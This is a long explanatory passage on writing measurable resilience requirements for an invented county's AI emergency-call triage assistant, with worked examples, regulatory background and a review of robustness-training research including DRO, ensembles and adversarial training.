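If the invented county were in the EU, its assistant would count as high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III lists systems that classify emergency calls. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. Its fourth paragraph requires them to be "as resilient as possible" but sets no minimum service level, maximum outage length or recovery time. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require it to declare how long the system takes to recover.

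Recital 75 comes closer to something a tester could use. It suggests mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves "predetermined boundaries", but it doesn't specify who sets those boundaries. Interruption alone is also not enough for a call centre, because people keep calling after the software stops.

The Act leaves the missing detail largely to technical standards, which are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A system in service before its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Such systems meant for public authorities must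 comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, so an assistant that the county already runs could have until then.

American guidance is voluntary and at an earlier stage. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced a NIST profile, which is a guide to applying the agency's AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. They list graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's stringent requirements. Their examples include an optimisation system that degrades "gracefully and transparently" while alerting human supervisors, and a plant monitor that people watch for changes "outside verified regions of validity" (roughly, outside its tested range). They promise measurable steps, but the two-page note contains no measurements, and no fuller draft seems to have followed by early December 2026.

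NIST is also writing a guide to AI and cybersecurity, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The preliminary draft is organised around the outcomes of NIST's existing cybersecurity framework, which run from governance to recovery. One of the draft's three focus areas is resilience against attacks that use AI. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), the draft drew more than 1,400 comments, and the agency was still revising it in the spring. A county could use it as a checklist of subjects to cover, but the guidelines are voluntary, so they don't bind a supplier to a recovery time.

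The lack of numbers is defensible because the AI Act covers exam marking and job applications as well as emergency calls, and no single recovery time would suit them all. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 15, technical solutions should fit the system's risks and context. But "as resilient as possible" is a poor basis for a contract, because the buyer and supplier can always dispute whether one more backup was possible at the price. They therefore have to agree on the numbers themselves.

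### A template with blanks

Most of what they need fits into one form of words:

> When disruption D occurs, the system keeps function F at or above level L, except for at most time T in total. It returns to level R within time S of the start of the disruption, and it alerts its operators to what has changed.

L is the minimum service level and S is the recovery time. T is a period of grace, since even a good backup takes a moment to start. In the invented flood, the requirement for losing the company that hosts the language model might read:

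> When the call centre loses its link to the model's host during a flood that brings up to 240 calls an hour, it still flags at least 85% of life-threatening calls, apart from periods totalling no more than 15 minutes. It flags at least 95% again within six hours of losing the link. Within two minutes of the loss, every dispatcher's screen shows that the link is down and which rules have replaced the model.

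The exact wording matters. The requirement defines the disruption as the loss of the link, whatever the cause, so the supplier can't avoid responsibility by arguing that a digger did the damage rather than the water. It applies the function to the whole centre because the model can't flag anything once its host is lost, and the county cares whether anybody spots the urgent calls. Without the words "in total", a system could pass while dropping below 85% for 14 minutes at a time, all night, with brief recoveries in between. The six hours run from the loss itself because, if they started only when somebody noticed, an undetected loss would never breach the limit.

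The function also needs a limit on false alarms. An assistant that flagged all 240 calls an hour would catch every life-threatening one and meet every limit above, but be useless to dispatchers. The invented assistant normally raises 33.6 flags an hour in a flood, about 11 of them wrong. A simpler backup would probably raise more, so the county might allow up to 50 an hour.

Finally, the template allows anything to happen during the 15-minute grace period, including a total stop. The county could rule this out by setting a floor, requiring that the share flagged never fall below 75%, which is what its dispatchers manage unaided.

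### Patterns from systems engineering

*Patterns for Resilience Requirements* (Brtis, McEvilley and Pennock, 2021), a systems engineering paper, provides a standard sentence for resilience requirements. It draws on the definition of resilience and on the parts shared by eight existing kinds of requirement, including those for emergency cooling in nuclear plants, protecting aircraft from strong radio fields and the lifeboat of the International Space Station. In the standard sentence, a *system* meets an *adversity*, which imposes a *stress* that affects a *capability*. The system must reach a *target* on a chosen *metric* during a stated *timeframe* and under stated *constraints*.

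The main example is a hospital that loses its outside power supply in bad weather. It must restore backup power to all life-support circuits within 300 milliseconds and be able to maintain it for 72 hours without maintenance or outside resources. The template above should have a place for that last condition. A reduced mode that depends on an engineer driving in from the next town may work in a drill but fail when the roads are flooded. The invented requirement should therefore add "without any help from outside the building".

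Separating adversity from stress is also useful. The stress is what acts on the system directly. When bad weather causes a loss of power, the weather is the adversity and the loss of power is the stress. Brtis and colleagues found that naming the stress can be important, which fits the advice to plan for lost functions before their causes. In its 2025 slides, the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) likewise advises engineers to observe the system instead of the adversary. The slides list several things that engineers can specify and test, including the time to detect a problem and the roles of people and automation in controlling the system. A requirement can therefore properly cover notices to operators, although the 2021 pattern has no slot for them.

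SEBoK gives a later version of the pattern in which the stress, the capability and the target can all vary over time. This suits a flood, where the county may tolerate less in the first hour than in the fifth. The newer pattern also includes a "determination method", which is a way to find out whether the system reached the target. This detail makes the requirement longer. Each sentence of the pattern covers one metric, so the five-part template becomes four or five separate statements, and a council that has to approve them may not read them all. It seems sensible to agree the short form first and let engineers expand it.

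RELAX, a requirements language that Jon Whittle, Pete Sawyer and colleagues published in 2009, suits systems that adapt themselves while running. The engineer first identifies the requirements that must always hold, such as "every call shall reach a dispatcher". The others can be relaxed, and the engineer writes these with phrases such as "as many as possible" or "as early as possible". For each of these, the engineer notes which feature of the surroundings is uncertain, what the system can observe, and how the observation relates to that feature. RELAX uses fuzzy logic, so a system can satisfy a requirement to a degree between 0 and 1 instead of only passing or failing.

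The AI Act's phrase "as resilient as possible" is worded like a RELAX requirement but lacks the notes. Even with the notes, such wording suits the designer better than the buyer. A centre that flags 75% of urgent calls satisfies "as many as possible" to some degree, but the buyer still has to specify in the contract whether that degree is enough. The two approaches work together if the template sets fixed limits and RELAX describes how the system should trade off its aims within them.

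### Adding up the lost performance

The template limits how long performance is low, but not the total harm. Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a measure of the total in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities* (2003), a paper on earthquakes. They plotted the quality of a community's infrastructure, Q(t), on a scale from 0 to 100%. Quality drops when the earthquake strikes at time t₀ and climbs back to 100% by time t₁ as repairs proceed. The loss is the area between the curve and the 100% line:

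loss = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

A smaller area means a more resilient community, whether it got there by losing less or by repairing faster. For the call centre, it makes more sense to measure from the normal level, N, than from 100%, because the assistant misses 5% of urgent calls on its best days. If P(t) is the share flagged at time t, the formula becomes:

lost performance = ∫ [N − P(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

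The unit is the percentage-point-hour, which is one percentage point of performance lost for one hour. When performance moves in steps, as it does below, the area can be calculated by adding up rectangles.

In the invented flood, the centre's link to the host fails and the share of life-threatening calls flagged drops from 95% to 75%. After 30 minutes, staff switch on a reduced mode, a short set of rules on the centre's own computers, and the share rises to 88%. Full service returns six hours after the link fails. The loss is 20 points × 0.5 hours = 10 percentage-point-hours in the first half-hour and 7 × 5.5 = 38.5 in the remaining five and a half hours, for a total of 48.5. Without the reduced mode, the total would be 20 × 6 = 120.

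Each area, multiplied by the number of life-threatening calls an hour and divided by 100, gives the number of extra calls the centre misses. At 24 such calls an hour, it misses about 12 more than normal with the reduced mode and about 29 more without it.

Yet the centre breaks its requirement, because it spent 30 minutes below 85% and the limit was 15. If staff had switched at 15 minutes, the loss would have been 20 × 0.25 + 7 × 5.75 = 45.25, a saving of only 3.25 percentage-point-hours, equivalent to less than one missed call. But a reduced mode that flagged 90% instead of 88% would save 11 percentage-point-hours, and restoring full service an hour sooner would save 7.

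The county could replace the time limit with a cap on the area, perhaps 50 percentage-point-hours. The table applies both rules to five invented designs.

| What happens after the link fails | Time below 85% | Lost performance | Extra missed calls | At most 15 minutes below 85% | At most 50 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% for six hours, with no reduced mode | 6 hours | 120 | 28.8 | Fails | Fails |
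| Reduced mode after 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 48.5 | 11.6 | Fails | Passes |
| Reduced mode after 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 45.25 | 10.9 | Passes | Passes |
| Steady 85% for six hours | None | 60 | 14.4 | Passes | Fails |
| Every screen freezes for 30 minutes, then full service | 30 minutes | 47.5 | 11.4 | Fails | Passes |

The last design shows the problem with using area alone. It scores slightly better than the reduced mode that started after 30 minutes, but for half an hour it leaves all 12 urgent callers unflagged. A time limit also lets staff act during the disruption. A supervisor knows to call in help 15 minutes after the link fails, but nobody can calculate the final area until service has returned.

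Time limits alone are not enough either, so a requirement also needs a floor. Without one, a centre could flag nothing for 15 minutes and exactly 85% for the remaining 5 hours 45 minutes, and still meet every time limit. Its loss would be 81.25 percentage-point-hours, well above that of the reduced mode that failed.

The conversion into missed calls assumes that calls arrive at a steady rate. If the first half-hour brought 20 life-threatening calls instead of 12, the early drop would cause 4 extra missed calls instead of 2.4, and a fast switch would matter more. Where planners expect a rush at the start, they should cap the number of extra missed calls directly.

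### Single scores

Buyers often want one figure for resilience, and SEBoK lists several candidates. One divides the performance delivered by the minimum needed and sums the result over time. In the invented flood, the reduced mode that started after 30 minutes averages 86.9% over the six hours. Dividing that by the 85% minimum gives 1.02, which looks like a pass because the good hours offset the bad half-hour.

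SEBoK's preferred metric, if an engineer must pick only one, is the expected availability of the required capability, which is the proportion of time at or above the required level, weighted by how likely each scenario is. Performance above that level can't offset time below it, but the metric ignores how far performance falls. The centre's share is at or above 85% for 92% of the six hours whether it falls to 75% or to zero in the first half-hour. A single score may be enough for comparing bids, but the contract should keep the separate limits.

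### Making the limits measurable

A requirement can contain exact numbers and still be impossible to check, as the 15-minute limit shows. At 24 life-threatening calls an hour, about six arrive in a quarter of an hour. If the centre flags five of the six, its share is 83%, below the limit. A reduced mode with a long-run share of 88% would miss at least one of six calls, and so appear to fail, in about 54% of quarter-hours. Even normal service, at 95%, would appear to fail in about a quarter of them. The county also won't know which calls were life-threatening until crews and hospitals report back, perhaps days later.

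The solution is to split the limit into two parts that somebody can observe. First, the reduced mode must flag at least 85% of the life-threatening calls in an agreed set of recordings. If the set has 1,000 life-threatening calls and the mode flags 88% of them, the margin of error from chance is about two percentage points either way. Second, the system must finish switching to the reduced mode within 15 minutes of losing the link, which its logs can record to the second. The quality of the test also depends on whether the recorded calls resemble those of the next flood, which is a separate question.

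The share flagged also leaves out calls that never reach the centre. If a phone mast fails in the valley with the worst flooding, residents there are no longer counted, and the share may even rise. The county could add a second function to the requirement, such as the proportion of districts from which calls are still arriving.

### Who sets the levels

Suppliers can give useful advice because they know what their product can do, but a supplier who writes the requirement has a strong incentive to set L just below what the existing product achieves. SEBoK recommends involving people who understand the possible adversities and asking users what they expect under bad conditions, including which degraded ways of working would still be useful to them. For the invented centre, this means consulting at least dispatchers and ambulance crews, and probably residents of the flood plain.

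Evidence can narrow the choice. If dispatchers flag 75% of urgent calls unaided, a minimum of 75% or lower is pointless, because the centre could meet it with the assistant switched off. The ceiling is 95%, the rate in normal service. Officials who answer to the public should choose the level between these limits, because they must judge how much money to spend on how much safety. They will find it easier to discuss the number of missed calls than a percentage. A minimum of 85% means accepting up to 3.6 missed life-threatening calls an hour, compared with 1.2 in normal service.

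The county can set more than one level. SEBoK mentions "resilience levels", which specify performance against adversities of increasing difficulty. The centre might have to keep 85% when it loses the host and 80% when it loses both the host and the location feed. If it loses everything except the phones, it might only have to tell dispatchers at once that they must work without the system. These levels also discourage suppliers from building a system that barely survives the named disruption and collapses under a harder one.

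### People the average hides

An overall level can hide very bad service to a small group. Suppose that 15% of the invented flood's life-threatening calls come from people who speak the local language poorly, and that the reduced mode depends on recognising certain phrases. It might flag 94% of urgent calls from everyone else but only 54% of theirs. The overall share would still be 88%, comfortably above the minimum. Over the five and a half hours in reduced mode, this group would make about 20 of the 132 life-threatening calls, but 9 of the 16 that the system missed.

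The remedy is to set a minimum for each group as well as for the whole, such as a flagged share of at least 80% in every language group and every district. Twenty calls in one flood are too few to judge a group's share with any confidence, so the check has to use recorded or acted calls gathered in advance. Someone also has to choose the groups, and any group they overlook will have no minimum of its own.

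Privacy law can make it difficult to check for unequal service, because the check may require recording a caller's ethnic origin or disability. The European Union already let providers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to deployers, the organisations that use the systems, where the processing is strictly necessary and with the same safeguards. A county could therefore run the check itself instead of relying on the supplier's assurances.

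### The price in ordinary times

Resilience costs money every year, but floods are rare. Suppose the invented reduced mode costs €60,000 a year, serious floods come once in five years, and the link to the host fails in 20% of them. If the reduced mode prevents about 17 missed calls in each failure, it prevents about 0.7 a year, at a cost of some €87,000 each. If switching at 15 minutes instead of 30 cost another €5,000 a year, each further call saved would cost about €160,000. Not every missed call ends in a death, and the county may well decide that both are worth the money, but it should know that the earlier switch costs more per call saved.

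The backup is better value if it is also useful in dry weather. If the link drops for four hours in an ordinary year, when the centre takes about three life-threatening calls an hour, a reduced mode that starts promptly catches about 1.6 more of them, and the cost per call falls to about €27,000. Planners who count only disasters will tend to undervalue a backup that staff also use at ordinary times.

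In SEBoK, "affordable resilience" means the balance between cost and resilience over a system's whole life, including the cost of adding protection late. Pendleton and colleagues argue that operators of critical infrastructure should build resilience in now, before AI becomes so embedded that changes are difficult and prohibitively expensive. Their forecast draws on experience with earlier technologies. Utilities, for example, connected their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats since. Even if the forecast is wrong, the advice is useful to buyers, because a supplier is probably more willing to accept a demanding recovery time before the contract is signed than after.

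A strict limit such as 15 minutes encourages designers to make the assistant switch to its reduced mode at the first sign of trouble, and some of those signs will be false. In the invented example, the share flagged falls from 95% to 88% during each needless hour in reduced mode, which adds 0.21 missed calls on a normal day. At about 11 such hours a year, the added misses would equal those the reduced mode prevents in floods and ordinary outages combined. The county's requirement should therefore also limit the time the assistant spends in reduced mode when nothing is wrong, perhaps to three hours a year.

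## Making the model withstand change, and where robustness engineering stops

Developers try to train a model that copes with as many of the listed disruptions as possible, so that the county has to rely on the assistant's reduced mode less often. Their five main methods are broader training data, simulated disturbances, adversarial training, ensembles and distributionally robust optimisation. Developers apply all five before the model enters service, and each requires more computing, lowers accuracy in ordinary conditions, or both.

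### Broader training data

The simplest method is to collect training examples from more kinds of conditions. For the invented assistant, developers would gather calls from past floods, from other counties and over bad phone lines, ask experienced dispatchers to label their urgency, and train the model on the mixture. They hope the model will learn what the conditions have in common and so handle conditions that nobody collected.

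In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. They trained versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on datasets of similar size but different content, then tested how often each version could name the object in a sketch.

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
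| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects from the list of possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Variety alone added about 11 points, and sketches of the tested objects added another 14. The 28.1% result shows the risk of partial coverage. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned the shortcut of classifying any sketch as one of the objects it had seen sketched. An assistant whose flood recordings all came from people trapped by water could make the same mistake and misjudge a heart attack on the night of a flood. Variety also has limits, since none of the mixtures without crude doodles produced a model that could recognize them well.

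A model can become more robust with little loss of ordinary accuracy. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) compares CLIP trained on 57 million photographs with CLIP trained after 13 million of them were replaced with drawings, paintings and similar images. Accuracy on such images rose from 17.8% to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs fell from 39.7% to 39.0%. For an emergency service, finding and labelling enough flood calls is probably a bigger problem than the lost accuracy.

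### Simulated disturbances

When real examples are scarce, developers can make them from ordinary recordings. They add wind noise, cut out syllables or delete the caller's location, then train the model on both versions with the original urgency label. This works only if the change doesn't affect the correct label. Wind noise doesn't alter how urgent a call is, but a flood changes the urgency of "there's water in the cellar", so that call needs a new label.

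Developers can also learn the disturbance from data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains a generative model to reproduce a natural variation, such as a change in contrast or brightness. The training procedure then searches for the variations that the image classifier handles worst. Developers can reuse the generative model on new datasets without retraining it.

For years, researchers tested this kind of robustness on ImageNet-C, a 2019 set of images with added blur, noise and weather. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that this set no longer tests anything new, because the web images used to train models already contain plenty of blur. They created six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles. A large model that recognised 99.8% of undistorted objects recognised between 24.6% and 88.2% of distorted ones, depending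 on the distortion. After training on more than 336,000 distorted images, it scored between 67.4% and 97.8%, while its accuracy on undistorted images fell only to 99.2%.

The training and the test used the same six distortions, so those gains show what simulation can achieve when developers predict the disturbance exactly. Li, Klein and colleagues ran the experiment to check that the task was solvable, and they don't recommend such training for general robustness.

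### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each training example that most increases the model's error. It applies that change and trains the model to give the original answer anyway. If θ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), x for the input, y for the right answer and δ for a change no larger than ε, the training solves:

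min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of loss(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Engineers developed adversarial training to defend against attackers, but it can also help with natural changes. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on recordings aimed at individual birds and tested them on general soundscapes from seven datasets. The better of two adversarial methods raised average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and to 0.42 for the other. On the dataset with heavy background noise and overlapping calls, it rose from 0.25 to 0.31 and 0.32. On a dataset where ordinary training already reached 0.68, the gain was at most 0.01, and on another dataset one network lost 0.01.

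The method needs extra computing during training but not afterwards. Emergency calls also vary with microphones, wind and traffic, so the result is relevant to the assistant's speech software. However, Heinrich and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to other audio tasks. Even the improved networks lost almost all their accuracy under the stronger attacks.

Other work has found that adversarial training can make a model worse under natural shifts. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) discusses this trade-off and identifies conditions in which the altered examples help. A developer therefore has to test the method on the shift in question.

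### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several models in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) describes the standard version, in which developers train several networks independently, run each input through all of them and average the outputs.

The benefit depends on how often the models fail together. Suppose that three versions of the invented assistant each miss 20% of life-threatening calls in a flood, or 4.8 an hour, and the centre follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority misses 10.4%, or 2.5 an hour. If all three models share three-quarters of their misses and the rest are independent, the majority misses 15.8%, or 3.8 an hour. Both cases require three times the computing of a single model.

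Language models seem closer to the second case. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When several models failed a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they are accurate or come from the same developer, so a buyer who picks the best few models may get the least variety.

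Voting can still reduce failures. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), taking the majority result from three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131 in one experiment. In another, reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if errors had been independent. A learned combination may do better than a plain vote. *Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift* (2026) combined models' outputs with internal signals to predict deaths across different intensive-care units, and matched or improved on strong single models.

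*Asymmetric Duos* points out that running an ensemble of several large models can be prohibitively expensive, and that copies adapted from one base model tend to be too alike to help much. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that ensembles only partly corrected models' overconfidence on satellite images under distribution shift.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data, so rare conditions count for little. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the parameters that minimise the worst expected loss over a stated set of distributions. If U is that set and Q is one distribution in it, DRO solves:

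min over θ of [ max over Q in U of the expected loss of θ under Q ]

Suppose training can produce three versions of the invented assistant, and there are two scenarios, an ordinary day and a flood. The loss is the share of life-threatening calls missed. Only 2% of the training calls come from floods.

| Version | Missed on an ordinary day | Missed in a flood | Average on the training data | Worst scenario |
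|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% | 5.3% | 20% |
| B | 7% | 12% | 7.1% | 12% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |

Ordinary training picks A, which has the lowest average. DRO over both scenarios picks C, which has the lowest worst-case result. Adding every mixture of the two scenarios doesn't change the choice, since no mixture is worse than the worst single scenario. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) states the same result for Group DRO, a version that treats groups of patients or callers as the scenarios.

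Which model DRO picks depends on the set of mixtures the developers choose, and they can't work out the right set mathematically. If they assume that floods will never supply more than half the calls, the worst mixtures give 12.5% for A, 9.5% for B and 11% for C, so DRO picks B. If they cap the share at 10%, it picks A, as ordinary training does.

Robustness can also make a model less accurate on ordinary days. With three life-threatening calls an hour, B would miss about 526 more of them a year than A, but catch 19 more in each ten-hour flood. B would miss fewer calls overall only if the county had more than 27 floods a year. The county would do better to run A normally and switch to B in a flood, but it would then need a dependable way to detect that a flood has begun.

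Recent tests have found modest gains. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods on five tabular datasets. The three DRO variants differ in how they define the set of distributions, and none uses group labels.

| Method | Average score | Score on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
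| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| CVaR-DRO | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| χ²-DRO | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| KL-DRO | 69.0 | 43.2 |

The best variant's worst-group score was about three points higher than the ordinary network's, but its average score was about two points lower. XGBoost, with no robust training, beat the other two variants on both measures. KL-DRO raised the worst-group score by 9.6 points on one dataset and lowered it by 9.1 on another.

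*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) is more favourable to DRO. It tested a new method, ALSO, on 14 tabular datasets with shifts, rare classes or extreme values, and ALSO performed best on most of them. Developers now also apply DRO to language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty and trains for the worst group. On present evidence, DRO is worth trying when the groups are known and the model does badly on one of them, but only alongside a well-tuned ordinary model.

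### Withstanding and recovering as separate skills

Most of these tests measure performance only while conditions are altered. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also measured what happens afterwards. They studied groups of software agents, such as drones that fly in formation, that learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward.

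The study covered 18 simulated tasks: six with robot hands, six with drone swarms, three in traffic control and three in power-grid voltage control. Li, Mao and colleagues trained agents with three common algorithms under standard settings, then changed one of 15 training settings at a time, which gave 34 variants. They applied 13 disturbances to the trained agents. Six corrupted the agents' observations and six corrupted their actions, with methods ranging from random noise to attacks that another program had learned. Half of these 12 affected every agent slightly, and the rest affected a single agent severely. The last disturbance changed physical conditions such as mass and speed.

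To measure robustness, the researchers added up the reward the agents earned while the disturbance continued. To measure resilience, they removed the disturbance, started a new run from the state it had left the agents in, and added up the reward from there. Together with one undisturbed test, this made 27 tests for each variant on each task. With 18 tasks, 34 variants and five repeats, the total was 82,620 experiments, which took about 230,000 GPU hours.

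Two drone tasks show how the skills can separate. In the first, two drones had to reach different goals. While small, hostile errors corrupted their observations, they got near the goals but couldn't hold position. Once the errors stopped, they recovered and reached the goals, so they were resilient but not robust. In the second task, two drones shared one goal among obstacles. They still reached it when the obstacles became larger and more numerous, with only minor collisions. But when they restarted close to the goal after the disturbance, one accelerated too hard and overshot, and neither could settle. These drones were robust but not resilient. (The paper's appendix prints the two headings the wrong way round.)

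Li, Mao and colleagues attribute the second failure to the starting position. In training, the drones started far from the goal, where strong acceleration was right. Near the goal, the drones' recent observations looked much the same but called for a different response. An assistant could have a similar problem after an outage if its training never included a screen full of half-sorted calls.

Across the study, agents that cooperated well in calm conditions tended to withstand mild disturbances and recover from them. This link and the link between robustness and resilience both weakened as disturbances became more severe. Success against one kind of disturbance did not reliably predict success against another. The paper calls observation, action and environment disturbances "uncorrelated", although its tests show only that results agree less between these kinds than within each one.

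Training settings made a large difference. In 9 of the 18 tasks, they affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did. Several changes usually helped on all three measures:

- Keep the saved version that scores best on cooperation, robustness and resilience combined, instead of the last one.
- Let the part of the system that judges situations learn faster than the part that chooses actions.
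- Use network units that pass on a weak signal where the standard type passes on none.

Giving every agent the same network, a common way to speed up learning, often hurt results, especially where agents had different jobs. GAE and PopArt, two standard techniques for estimating and scaling rewards, often hurt results too. Using the best settings for each task improved cooperation by an average of 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%.

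These averages are probably optimistic, because the researchers don't describe testing their chosen settings on a separate set of disturbances. Their measure of resilience is also narrower than a county needs. It covers agents that resume work in an awkward position, but not broken equipment, repair crews or recovery time. Even so, the study is good evidence that testing robustness can't replace testing recovery.

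### Robust yet fragile

The evidence so far suggests that protection against one disturbance may not help with another. An older argument is that such protection can make a system more fragile. Carlson and Doyle's paper *Highly Optimized Tolerance* makes this case using a model of a forest.

The forest is a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each either empty or holding a tree. A spark lands somewhere, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the average density of trees left afterwards. In a randomly planted forest, yield rises with density up to a point and then collapses, because one fire can reach almost every tree. A designer who knows where sparks usually land can plant far more densely, using rows of empty squares as firebreaks. Such designs kept yields above 0.9. They put most firebreaks where sparks are common and leave large unbroken stands where sparks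 are rare.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the risk. Suppose a forest has 90 trees in the north and 90 in the south, with enough firebreaks to make 12 separate stands. If 90% of fires start in the north, the best layout has nine stands of 10 trees there and three stands of 30 in the south. It loses 12 trees per fire on average, compared with 15 for 12 equal stands. If fires later start equally often in both halves, the tuned layout loses 20 trees per fire, while equal stands still lose 15. If 90% start in the south, the tuned layout loses 28.

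Small construction errors matter too. One tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through, whereas one extra tree in a forest of randomly placed trees changes little. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) calls such systems "robust-yet-fragile" and gives the example of the internet, which copes well with swings in traffic but is highly sensitive to software bugs. One remedy Carlson and Doyle describe is to accept less than the maximum yield in order to keep some slack.

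They stress that their forest doesn't realistically represent any particular system. It is fragile because it has a fixed budget for firebreaks, so each one in the north means one fewer in the south. Training a model doesn't always involve this trade-off. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced photographs with drawings, accuracy on photographs hardly changed. But in other cases, sketches of some objects lowered accuracy on others, and KL-DRO hurt the worst group it was meant to protect. For AI models, there is good evidence that protection often fails to transfer but only scattered evidence that it creates new weaknesses, and developers should test for both.

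### Whether very broad training closes the gaps

Supporters of large models can reply that the forest argument applies to designers who pick a few hazards. In their view, training a model on much of the web covers so many conditions that nobody has to guess which ones matter.

Two studies support this. Li, Klein and colleagues also tested 19 people on their distorted images, in 11,400 trials. The best models matched or beat the best person overall, although the models had probably never seen such images. A few years earlier, people did far better than models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that newer image models' confidence stayed in line with their accuracy under severe shifts, while older models became much too confident.

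Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the explanation directly. CLIP reached 39.6% accuracy on drawings and paintings when trained on a random sample of 57 million web images, but only 17.8% when trained on the same number of photographs. Roughly 8–14% of the random sample had been drawings, paintings and similar images. The gap was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new kinds of image therefore came from training on those kinds. In Kempf and colleagues' experiment, more varied training data did help with a style the model had never seen, but less than examples of that style did.

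These experiments used far smaller models than the leading ones of late 2026, which probably have narrower gaps. Outsiders can't easily measure how much narrower, because they rarely know what is in the training data and so can't tell which tests are new to the model.

Broad training helps most with variation that people have recorded widely, such as noise, accents and unusual wording, so a county should start from a broadly trained model. It helps less with new local facts. Training on last year's web pages can't teach a model that a burst bank has turned cellar flooding on one street into a threat to life. Even a perfect model can't rank calls after the link to its host has failed, give dispatchers more time, or adjust to the county's new priorities unless somebody enters them.

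### Dividing the effort

Wang and colleagues say a system should withstand slight to moderate disturbances and restore itself after strong ones. Dividing the work by severity is a sensible start, but it leaves out how often a disruption happens and how fast it does harm. The expected extra misses used earlier to rank the disruptions account for both frequency and duration.

The county can reduce extra misses through better training, which makes the shortfall in the share flagged smaller, or through faster recovery, which ends it sooner. Unfamiliar calls topped that ranking, causing 32.4 extra misses per flood through a shortfall of 15 points over ten hours. Training that cuts the shortfall to 9 points prevents 13 of these misses, as does correcting the problem after six hours instead of ten. For this disruption alone, the county should buy whichever is cheaper.

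The faster correction may also help with other disruptions. If it shortens the trouble with "water in the cellar" from ten hours to six, it prevents another 4.8 misses. Training on unfamiliar calls might help there too, but the evidence on transfer gives little reason to count on it.

A workable rule is to pay first for basic recovery from the loss of each essential function, including a way to notice the loss, a reduced mode and a rehearsed repair. This comes first because it covers causes that nobody listed, and Bennis and colleagues consider resilience the only viable answer to events beyond a system's prior knowledge. Each further euro should then go where it prevents the most expected harm, after accounting for any accuracy lost on ordinary days. If two options are about equal, the one that improves recovery is preferable.

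The exception is harm that happens faster than anyone can respond. An earthquake alert must be correct within seconds, so its designers have to put most of their effort into the first estimate. Call centre staff have hours to correct a bad ranking, but only minutes if a caller has stopped breathing. For such calls, the county should pay for better training even when faster recovery looks cheaper on average.

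The county should repeat the calculation after each purchase. For example, once it can correct the problem with unfamiliar calls within six hours, the training would prevent only 7.8 misses per flood instead of 13.

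## Detecting that conditions have left the tested range

In the invented flood, nobody noticed the fault with the unfamiliar calls for ten hours, so nobody could correct it. The county therefore needs a detector, which is software that raises an alarm when conditions leave the assistant's tested range.

### Why nothing looks wrong

When an ordinary program fails, it often stops or displays an error. But the assistant places every call, however strange, in one of three urgency groups, so its wrong answers have the same form as its right ones. As Leach (2026) writes in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, an AI system can be "available, responsive, and still be quietly wrong". A dashboard that tracks only uptime would not show these errors.

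Dispatchers may not notice either. When unfamiliar calls cut the share of life-threatening calls that the assistant flags from 95% to 80%, it misses 4.8 an hour instead of 1.2. If 12 dispatchers share the work, each handles one additional missed call about every three hours and 20 minutes, too rarely to reveal a pattern.

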